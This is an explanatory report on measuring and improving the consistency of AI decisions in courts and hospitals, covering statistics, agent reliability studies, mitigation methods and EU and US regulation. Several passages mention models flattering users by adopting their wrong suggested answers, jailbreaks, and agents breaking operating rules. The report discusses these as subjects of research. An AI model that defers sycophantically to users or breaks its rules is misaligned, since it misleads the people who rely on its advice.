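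The main limitation of pass^k is that it requires a known correct answer. It can't score the 500 split appeals unless the researcher treats the court's decision as correct. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time gets zero, so a low score may reflect either inconsistency or a repeated error. The score also falls as k increases. A tool that is right 99% of the time on one claim has only a 37% chance of being right on all 100 of 100 independent runs.

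### How many runs and how many cases

A perfect result from a small test is weak evidence of consistency. The table shows how much a given number of runs on a single case can reveal.

| Runs on one case | Chance of seeing a minority answer that occurs in 1% of runs | Highest minority rate still plausible if none appears (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
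| 299 | 95% | 1% |

The second column is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n runs. The third is the reversal rate at which n runs would all agree only 5% of the time, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Twenty runs, the number used in the experiment on split appeals, are therefore enough to identify a case that is close to even, but not to rule out a reversal in one run out of ten.

To show with 95% confidence that rewording changes fewer than 1% of decisions, a hospital needs to test about 299 independent cases and find no changed decisions. If one decision changes, it needs 473 cases in total. It needs this many cases for each group it wants to make a claim about, so a claim about patients over 80 requires at least 299 patients over 80.

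Ten rewordings of each of 30 files give 300 comparisons, but these are not independent. If one rewording leaves the decision on a file unchanged, the others probably will too. In the worst case, all ten rewordings of a file give the same result, and the test is only as informative as 30 independent comparisons. Even if no decisions flipped, the true flip rate could then be as high as 9.5%. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add cases than runs when estimating an overall flip rate, and to add runs when deciding whether a particular case is stable.

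### Flips that cancel out

A hospital testing whether the wording of patient notes affects an AI tool's advice should count changes in each direction separately. Suppose the tool recommends admitting 100 of 200 patients based on the original notes. After the notes are reworded, it recommends sending 15 of those patients home and admitting 15 others. The admission rate is still 50%, so comparing only the rates would miss that 30 patients (15%) received different advice.

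When more flips go one way than the other, the hospital has to check whether chance could explain the imbalance. For instance, 15 of 20 flips might be towards admission and 5 towards home. If rewording favoured neither direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This would be some evidence that the new wording makes the tool more cautious, as well as less consistent.

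### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, applies repeated testing to AI agents. The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and identified four recurring dimensions. The table gives the range of scores for 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is the best possible score.

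| Dimension | What it covers | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs are similar when the same task is run again | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up under reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks its operating rules, and how serious the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

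The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters.

The latest version of the paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors such as wrong answer keys, leaving 26. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that support that setting. Neither benchmark contains legal or medical decisions, so the methods are more useful here than the exact scores.

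Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Outcome consistency, which measures how regularly an agent succeeds or fails at the same task, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the tracker. Agents were better at repeating the types of action they used (0.77–0.90) than the order in which they used them (0.58–0.78). Some of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, because two runs can have the same mix of actions in a different order, but not the reverse. The order could matter to a court or hospital that has to document how it reached a decision, though two different orders can be equally proper.

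Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

On robustness, most agents coped well with tool failures, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely. The paper measures this as:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1

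Newly failed and newly solved tasks can cancel out in this ratio. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, then fails 15 of those but solves 15 others after the tasks are reworded, it still gets a perfect score. The tracker's scores of 0.76 to 0.96 are therefore evidence of how much performance falls, but not of how many outcomes change.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. One measure is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings were no better than guessing for identifying the tasks they had got right.

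### The error in the outcome-consistency formula

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained an error that gave a score of zero to every task with both successes and failures. For each task, the formula divided the variance of the results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the result from 1. It used the sample variance, which for K runs always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). The division therefore gave K/(K − 1), whatever the mix of successes and failures. With five runs, this was 1.25, so the score came to −0.25, and the formula replaced negative scores with zero.

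An agent that succeeded four times out of five thus got the same score as one that succeeded three times. The average over all tasks was just the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. After four readers independently reported the mistake, the researchers changed the formula to:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
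|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected formula divides the variance of the observed runs by 0.25, the largest variance that any set of successes and failures can have. Princeton University's tracker describes the correction as a switch to observed variance, but the new divisor was also necessary. The observed variance is exactly p(1 − p), so dividing it by p(1 − p) would give 1, and every mixed task would still score zero. The final paper's main table gives the correct formula, but one appendix still describes the old approach.

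Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan earlier reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint. The tracker's range of 55% to 87% is higher, but this does not show that agents improved by that much, because the researchers had changed the formula, added newer models and closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA tasks.

With five runs, the corrected measure also makes an inconsistent agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average about 0.2.

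The score also depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it. An agent that almost always fails has little room to vary. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of all ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72%. One remedy is to compare each agent's variation with the most that an agent of the same accuracy could show. That lowers the score of the least accurate agent to about 0.64 and that of the most accurate to about 0.77. (These are rough figures, because the tracker combines two benchmarks.)

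### Comparing reliability with accuracy

The paper's main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over about two years of model releases. The newest models on the tracker, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, follow the same pattern. They are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither of these two is more reliable than the model it replaced. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer service benchmark. He seems to have swapped the two, since the paper found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, which tests customer service, and hardly any on GAIA, the general benchmark. His figures also predate the corrected formula.

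Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because the scales differ. The most accurate agent on the tracker is 63 percentage points more accurate than the least accurate one, but its reliability score is only 16 points higher (0.85 against 0.69), about a quarter of the accuracy gain. However, the least accurate agent's reliability was already much closer to 1 than its accuracy, so it had less room to rise. The most accurate agent closes 76% of the gap to perfect accuracy and 52% of the gap to perfect reliability, so by this measure reliability still lags, but by much less.

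Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the preprint's trend continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, but they think high-stakes work without human review would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

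### Checks that need no correct answer

Accuracy and pass^k are no help when nobody knows the right decision, as in many bail hearings. If a court detains a defendant, nobody will ever learn whether that person would have committed a crime on release. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for sets of decisions that can't all be right. Their checks have a general form:

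if the cases are related in way P, the decisions must be related in way Q

If two defendants are identical except that one has an extra conviction, a court should not grant bail to the one with the extra conviction and deny it to the other. A model that does so has made at least one mistake, whatever the right decision is in each case.

Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, all clearly better or clearly worse than the original. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one for 78 suspects (5%). The model had several chances to contradict itself on each suspect, so the rate per comparison was probably lower. The files also contained only a few facts, which the researchers think made it easier for the model to apply a simple rule. A full case file might produce more contradictions.

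The researchers' other legal test used a small model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that its meaning had not changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction rarely flipped, and only when the model's predicted probability was already close to 50%. When they chose the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

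A flip rate therefore depends heavily on which sentence the researcher rewords. A hospital would want to use random changes to estimate how often ordinary rewording will affect a decision and targeted changes to find weaknesses, but it should not report the targeted results as the rate that patients will experience. The large gap between the two directions also shows that this model's errors would not have cancelled out.

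These checks also need a baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. In a separate forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of future events, wording each question in several ways. They then repeated identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large contradictions.

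Consistency checks are necessary even for highly capable models. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, sometimes gave very different winning chances for the same position after researchers rotated the board. Such failures were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The check works only if each altered file really is worse in every relevant respect, which lawyers would have to confirm. An extra conviction usually counts against a defendant, but a file showing several past arrests and a perfect record of returning to court might count in their favour. (The criminal records in this experiment gave only the number and type of crimes, so this problem does not explain the 78 failures.) Medical checks need the same care, because a normal test result should sometimes make advice less urgent, although a dangerous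 symptom never should.

A failed consistency check does not show which decision was wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo may have been too harsh on the suspect with the shorter record or too lenient on the one with the longer record. Passing proves even less, because a model that denied bail to everyone would never contradict itself. To detect this problem, a court would also need to test the model on some cases in which lawyers agree that the defendant should go free.

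## What makes decisions more consistent, and what each method leaves unsolved

Suppose the hospital's tests show that its tool's advice on Ruth changes between runs and when a nurse rewords the notes. The hospital could change the model, the software that runs it, or the procedure for using it. These methods remove different kinds of variation, so one that makes repeated runs match may not stop rewording from changing the advice.

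### Making every run identical

A model at a temperature of zero gives identical answers if the software always does its additions in the same order, as Thinking Machines showed in its 1,000-run test. This makes the model slower: in a separate test by the company, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in the amount of text a server could produce. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of a server handling eleven requests by 56%.

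Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. Their software processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so that other users' requests cannot change the order of the additions. It generated text 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order routines. A hospital that runs its own model could also use the deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source server program. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this mode.

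Identical runs help with audits and appeals because someone can reproduce the decision later. But Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only for the same text on the same hardware, software and number format. If GPT-4o had run this way, it would have found for the same side in all 20 runs of the Colorado case, but the case would have been just as close. Rewording one sentence might have reversed the result, and rerunning the original text would no longer have revealed that risk.

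### Voting over repeated runs

A hospital can also run the tool several times on the same file and take the most common recommendation. If a single run gives the majority answer 70% of the time, at least two of three runs will give it 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The table extends this to more runs, assuming two possible answers and independent runs.

| One run gives the majority answer | Three votes | Five votes | 21 votes |
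|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 82.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps least in the closest cases. If a model chooses one of two answers in 70% of its runs on a file, two separate five-run votes on that file would still disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs. A clinician who sees only "admit" also cannot tell a 3–2 result from a 5–0 one unless the system shows the count.

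Comparing repeated runs would not reveal an error that every run shares. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers to each question in a medical exam set, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a small model. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are highly self-consistent and also highly prone to mistakes that clinicians have confirmed.

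When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting across repeated runs makes the right answer rarer. If a model is right in 30% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a five-run vote is right only 16% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined. Neither early agreement between answers nor the model's uncertainty about its next words identified the problems on which voting lowered accuracy.

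### Voting over models and rewordings

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here, N is the number of voters, p is each voter's chance of being right, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. N correlated voters carry as much information as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten models judging other models' answers. The formula makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's figure. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 4.8.

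In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a vote of 15 models with each model alone. The vote did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly against 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably also contributed.

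Voting over rewordings could instead reduce the effect of one nurse's style. The hospital could fix five ways of presenting each file, run the tool on all five and take the majority answer. But the result could depend on which wordings the hospital picked. In the insurance experiment, one very small model's answers to the nine question formats split five to four on nearly every scenario. A vote would have made each of those answers look settled, even though replacing one format could have reversed it. The voting experiments above used repeated runs or different models, so they do not show how much voting over rewordings would help.

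### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Unlike voting, consistency training changes the model itself to try to make it less sensitive to irrelevant cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record the model's answer to a plain question. They then add a cue, such as a user saying they prefer a particular wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version trains the model so that its internal calculations match on the two prompts.

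With the first version, Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong option the user had suggested on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about one percentage point for both models. Training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, instead of its own answers cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

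This training uses the model's own answer as the target, so it can reinforce a wrong answer. If ChatGPT Health under-triages the asthma attack with or without a friend's remark, the training won't correct the error. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they filtered their safety training data to prevent this. *Position* (2026) argues for making consistency a training goal, but it also cites evidence that such training can amplify a model's tendency to agree with users.

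*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cues named an option without giving a reason, as in "I believe the answer is B". All four versions made the models follow wrong cues less, but they reduced the influence of correct cues at least as much, typically 1.1 to 1.4 times as much.

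Whether this is a fault depends on where the cue comes from. A bare guess is not evidence, so a consistent model should ignore it even when it happens to be right. But a specialist's suggestion is usually better than a guess, and a relative may be reporting a symptom. Gupta and colleagues did not test relatives' observations, so a hospital would need to check that a model trained to ignore relatives' opinions does not also ignore the symptoms they report.

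The training's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. The cue always came before the question in the training examples, and when the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. For one of the methods, training with cues in several positions helped, but correct cues still lost their influence. Gupta and colleagues cite a more promising approach in which other researchers made the cue right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers. Those models still performed well when the cue was right, but the method requires questions with known answers, which many close legal and medical cases lack.

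### Rewarding consistency across a group of prompts

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for consistency. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They wrote a male and a female version of real questions about jobs and investments, using phrases such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl".

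Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers and makes the better ones more likely. In each round, the model answers both versions of a question three times, with no earlier conversation in the prompt. The software gives every answer a reward and works out how it compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

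If four answers earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the first answer more likely and the last less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and uses a penalty to keep the model close to a reference version.

The reward in this experiment combined two scores:

reward = α × informativeness + β × stability, where α + β = 1

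Informativeness was text entropy, which measures how varied the symbols in an answer are and is different from decision entropy. Stability was higher when the answers to the male and female versions had similar text entropy. The table gives the averages before and after training. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if gender made no difference.

| Questions | Male version | Female version | p-value |
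|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments, before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments, after | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training. The results for individual questions changed even less. Of the 51 questions, 3 had a gap significant at the 5% level before training and 2 did afterward, and chance alone would produce 2 or 3.

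A more serious problem is that text entropy does not measure the content of the advice. "Buy bonds, not shares" and "Buy shares, not bonds" contain the same words, so they have essentially the same entropy. A model that recommended engineering to men and nursing to women could score perfectly on stability. Prabhune and colleagues accept that their measure may miss qualities that users care about, but a larger limitation is that the experiment cannot show that men and women received the same recommendations.

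The algorithm could still be useful if the hospital rewarded the tool for giving the same recommendation when only the patient's gender changes. A tool that admitted everyone would also get the full reward, so training would need to include pairs of files that differ in a material fact, such as low oxygen, and reward the tool for changing its decision when it should.

### Splitting the decision into fixed criteria

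A hospital can have the model fill in a form and use a fixed rule to turn the entries into a decision. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like this, built for medical billing. In the United States, the code a doctor bills for a visit often depends on how complex the medical decisions were. Official guidelines grade three elements: the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk. A visit counts at a given level only if at least two of the three reach that level.

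The model reads the visit note, rates the three elements and checks its ratings against lists of common errors. Each rating is the majority vote of three runs, and an ordinary program applies the two-out-of-three rule and selects the code. The rule prevents some of the model's inconsistency from affecting the result. If the ratings for problems and risk are both "moderate", the result stays moderate even if the data rating switches between "low" and "moderate". But if problems are rated "moderate" and data "low", the same switch in the risk rating changes the result.

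On 99 real visits, the system was right 4.7 percentage points more often than the best single prompt, a difference of about five visits. Its accuracy also varied less, by ±0.6 points compared with ±2.2, although individual codes can change while the average stays steady. The researchers work for Oracle, which developed the system for its own health records software. They counted a code as correct if it matched one in-house expert's reading of the rules, and that expert disagreed with the professional coders on 65 of 117 visits in the development data.

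Legal tests often divide into elements in the same way. But in the Colorado case, the form would have to include the ambiguous question that decided the outcome. The model's answer to that question could still change from run to run, and the rule would then produce a different verdict. The court could at least see from the form which element was in doubt.

A form can also leave out a reason that should count. If the hospital's form records Ruth's oxygen level, breathing rate and age but has no space for her wish to go home, the tool will treat all patients with the same three values alike, whether or not they want to go home.

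### Removing details before the decision

If a detail should not matter, a hospital could remove it before the model sees the file. Ordinary software can delete a name or race field the same way every time. Removing details from free text is harder and may require another model. That model could be inconsistent or leave out a symptom, as may have happened with the generated summaries in the MedPerturb experiment.

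Whether a detail is relevant also depends on the question. Normal blood results should not affect whether a suicidal patient is shown a crisis line number, but abnormal ones can confirm ketoacidosis. A filter that treated blood results the same way for every patient would get one of these cases wrong. A hospital could instead give the model a shortened file when it checks for suicide risk and the full file when it checks for ketoacidosis.

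*Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that removes distracting answer options instead of facts. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The software then replaces the model's choice with "none of the options" and asks again. If the model picks the replacement, its first answer stands. Otherwise, the model chooses between its first and second answers.

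Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, narrowing the answer options raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 77.4% for Olmo 2 7B and from 85.2% to 86.2% for GPT-4o mini, but generated about 2.2 times as much text. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a general exam that includes law and medicine, at 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. Narrowing the options also sometimes led a model to abandon a correct first answer. These results measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence that removing details from a patient's file would make decisions more consistent.

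### When the model changes

All these methods can stop working as expected after an update. Further training changes a model's parameters, and therefore the probabilities of the words it produces, so the same patient's file could lead to admission on Monday and discharge on Tuesday with no change in the patient's condition. A new system prompt or a different set of retrieved documents can have the same effect.

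Even harmless training can change how a model responds to irrelevant cues. After Gupta and colleagues gave their models 125 further training steps on ordinary instructions, every model followed wrong cues more often, including the originals, which had never had consistency training. The experiment was small, used small models and did not test a commercial update, but it suggests that a hospital cannot assume an earlier consistency result still holds after a model is updated.

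Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, which keeps the parameters the same for as long as the provider offers that version. The model's existing mistakes also remain, and the provider may still change the hardware or server software, which can cause small differences in rounding.

Before switching, the hospital can run a reference set of cases on both versions. Suppose that two runs of the old version disagree on 15 of 500 cases, while a run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree on 45. The update probably caused about 30 disagreements beyond those expected from ordinary variation. Clinicians can then read the cases where the advice changed and judge whether the new advice is better. The reference set can't reveal changes in types of cases it doesn't contain, and the hospital has to keep it private to keep those cases out of a later model's training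 data.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

The hospital could run each file five times and send it to a doctor unless all five runs agree. This would catch 83% of files on which the tool gives its less common answer in 30% of runs, but only 41% of files on which it does so in 10%. Of two patients with identical files, one could therefore see a doctor while the other gets the tool's advice.

This check would also miss the unanimous errors that Wang and colleagues found. They tried to identify these errors in two ways. First, they measured whether the eight answers gave compatible reasons. Then they had the model search for evidence against its own answer and asked it the question eight more times with that evidence in the prompt. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, and correct answers in 3.3% to 5.5%.

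Using both signals, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and left the rest for a clinician. If these figures are for the same exam questions as the 13.4% error rate, the system would refer about 45 of every 100 unanimous answers, and about 8 of those 45 would be wrong. Referring 45 at random would catch about 6 wrong answers, so the method is better than chance, but most of the answers the clinician checked would already be right.

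The system also has a statistical guarantee that errors among the questions it answers will stay below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble those used to set the threshold, so a new model or a different group of patients would require recalibration. The limit in this test was 15%, above the 13.4% error rate of unanimous answers on the exam before any filtering.

### Whether a human reviewer restores consistency

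A reviewer can bring in facts that no model has. Ruth's doctor can examine her, ask who will be at home and explain the risk. That may lead to a better decision, but another doctor might still decide differently. On the typical ValuePrism dilemma, the physicians split 18 to 7, so two of them chosen at random would agree about 58% of the time. Two runs of a tool that gives its majority answer 70% of the time would agree equally often. Sending such cases to whichever doctor is on duty would therefore leave decisions about as inconsistent as the tool's.

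The reviewer may also defer to the model. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and others in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model. The physicians had been trained about AI and could choose whether to consult the model. This is good evidence that human reviewers do not reliably catch a model's errors. The result concerns accuracy rather than how often physicians agreed with each other, so it does not settle whether review makes decisions more consistent.

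Consistency can rise while accuracy falls. Ten doctors might split six to four on Ruth's case on their own, but nine to one in favour of a wrong recommendation if they all see it. A trial could measure both effects by giving several doctors the same files, some with no advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice, and comparing their agreement and accuracy.

The hospital could reduce deference to the tool by having the doctor record a decision before seeing the tool's. A second doctor could then review any case where the two disagreed. This would take more of the doctors' time, and it would not help when the first doctor and the tool made the same mistake.

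## What consistency requirements follow for deployment

Even with a better tool and a second doctor, Ruth's hospital has to decide how much inconsistency it can accept. Several European and American rules call for dependable AI systems, and one European statute includes the word "consistently", but none sets a maximum flip rate.

### Consistent performance in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems that courts and hospitals use as "high-risk". *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

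The words "in those respects" limit this duty. A system's accuracy can stay level while its answers to individual patients change. Suppose a triage service chooses between two possible answers and is right for 90 of every 100 patients each month, with its errors falling at random. Two runs on the same files would disagree on about 18 of every 100 patients. The service's accuracy is still steady, so on a literal reading it satisfies this sentence of the Act.

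Another paragraph of Article 15 comes closer to requiring the consistency that patients need. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when people interact with the system. A nurse who rewords Ruth's notes is interacting with the system, so a provider (the company that develops it) would find a high flip rate hard to defend. But the requirement sets no numerical threshold. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not make them declare its stability.

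The article leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to future benchmarks, which the Commission has to encourage. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. (A recital explains a law but creates no duties of its own.)

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

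| System | Part of the Act | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that drafts judgments for a court | Annex III, point 8(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI arbitrator whose decisions have legal effects | Annex III, point 8(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks emergency patients without assessing them clinically | Annex III, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage software that needs independent approval as a medical device | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

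Point 8(a) of the Act (Springlex, 2024) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a specific case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A law firm's research tool probably falls outside this point because the firm's lawyers use it, not a court.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives a tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply as an example of a high-risk system. It lists keyword search engines and tools that only improve the style of a finished judgment as not high-risk. The Commission would also exempt a case-law database that summarises decisions and search results, although a summary can vary between runs and influence a judge.

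Another example on the page is a tool for repetitive cases that groups claims with similar facts, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one. A court would probably buy it to decide similar cases consistently. But if the tool fails to detect the fact that sets a claim apart, it will treat that claim like the others in its group and supply a precedent for doing so.

For hospitals, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists software that ranks emergency department patients and chatbots that rate the urgency of a mental health crisis, if they make no clinical assessment. Software that makes one may be a medical device. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports lawyer Nils Lölfing's rule of thumb that an AI device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it, which means roughly Class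 IIa and above under EU device law. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not high-risk under this rule.

Some triage systems may meet both descriptions. Under the Omnibus, their providers must follow the device approval procedure, and the draft guidelines that Eglovitch describes would classify them under Annex I, which suggests that the 2028 date applies. A provider that is unsure whether its software is a device would be safer planning for 2027. All these examples are uncertain because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is only a draft.

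Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when standards appear, so companies should not count on another extension. The exemption gives providers an incentive to launch early and change little. The recital on the exemption does not settle whether replacing the language model inside an otherwise unchanged tool is a significant change of design. It should count as one, because a new model can change individual decisions.

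The requirements for device makers may also change. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that can limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where product law already protects people equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move the AI requirements into device law. According to Eglovitch, Lölfing advises documenting robustness and human oversight in the device file, which would be useful under either system.

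### American device rules and guidance for judges

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from that category. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

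Under the exclusion, readable reasons serve as a safeguard, and they do protect against some errors. A doctor who reads a tool's reasons for admitting Ruth can notice that it has misread her oxygen level. But, as with the split appeals, sound reasons would not show the doctor that another run of the tool would send Ruth home.

A triage service for patients cannot use this exclusion, because its users are not health professionals. Whether the FDA regulates it as a device still depends on its intended use.

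The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan for AI devices that it does regulate. The manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make those updates without a new application each time. This comes close to a duty to retest after an update, but the manufacturer proposes the tests, and the statute does not require them to measure a flip rate.

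Guidance for judges relies on them to check AI output themselves. The judiciary of England and Wales, which first issued guidance in 2023 and revised it in 2025, holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify, and warns that the quality of an answer depends partly on the prompt. In interim guidance from July 2025, the US federal judiciary cautions against delegating decisions to AI and urges extra care with novel legal questions. Both sets of guidance are sensible, but neither provides a measured standard of consistency.

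### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that proposed Rule 707 would apply the same criteria when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. The drafting committee's example was an AI report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

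If the report reached that conclusion in only 12 of 20 runs, the other side could argue that the method was unreliable. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings under such a rule to cover error rates and how developers validated their tools. A court could also ask how many prompts a party had tried, which would discourage prompt shopping. However, the proposal sets no threshold, and it covers only evidence that a party offers, so it would not apply to a judge who privately asks a chatbot what "landscaping" means.

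The rule is not in force. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Lawyers objected that it could burden routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it might require. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports a narrower wording from Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, which would cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". Her wording would probably not cover ordinary surveillance footage but would still cover a model's diagnosis.

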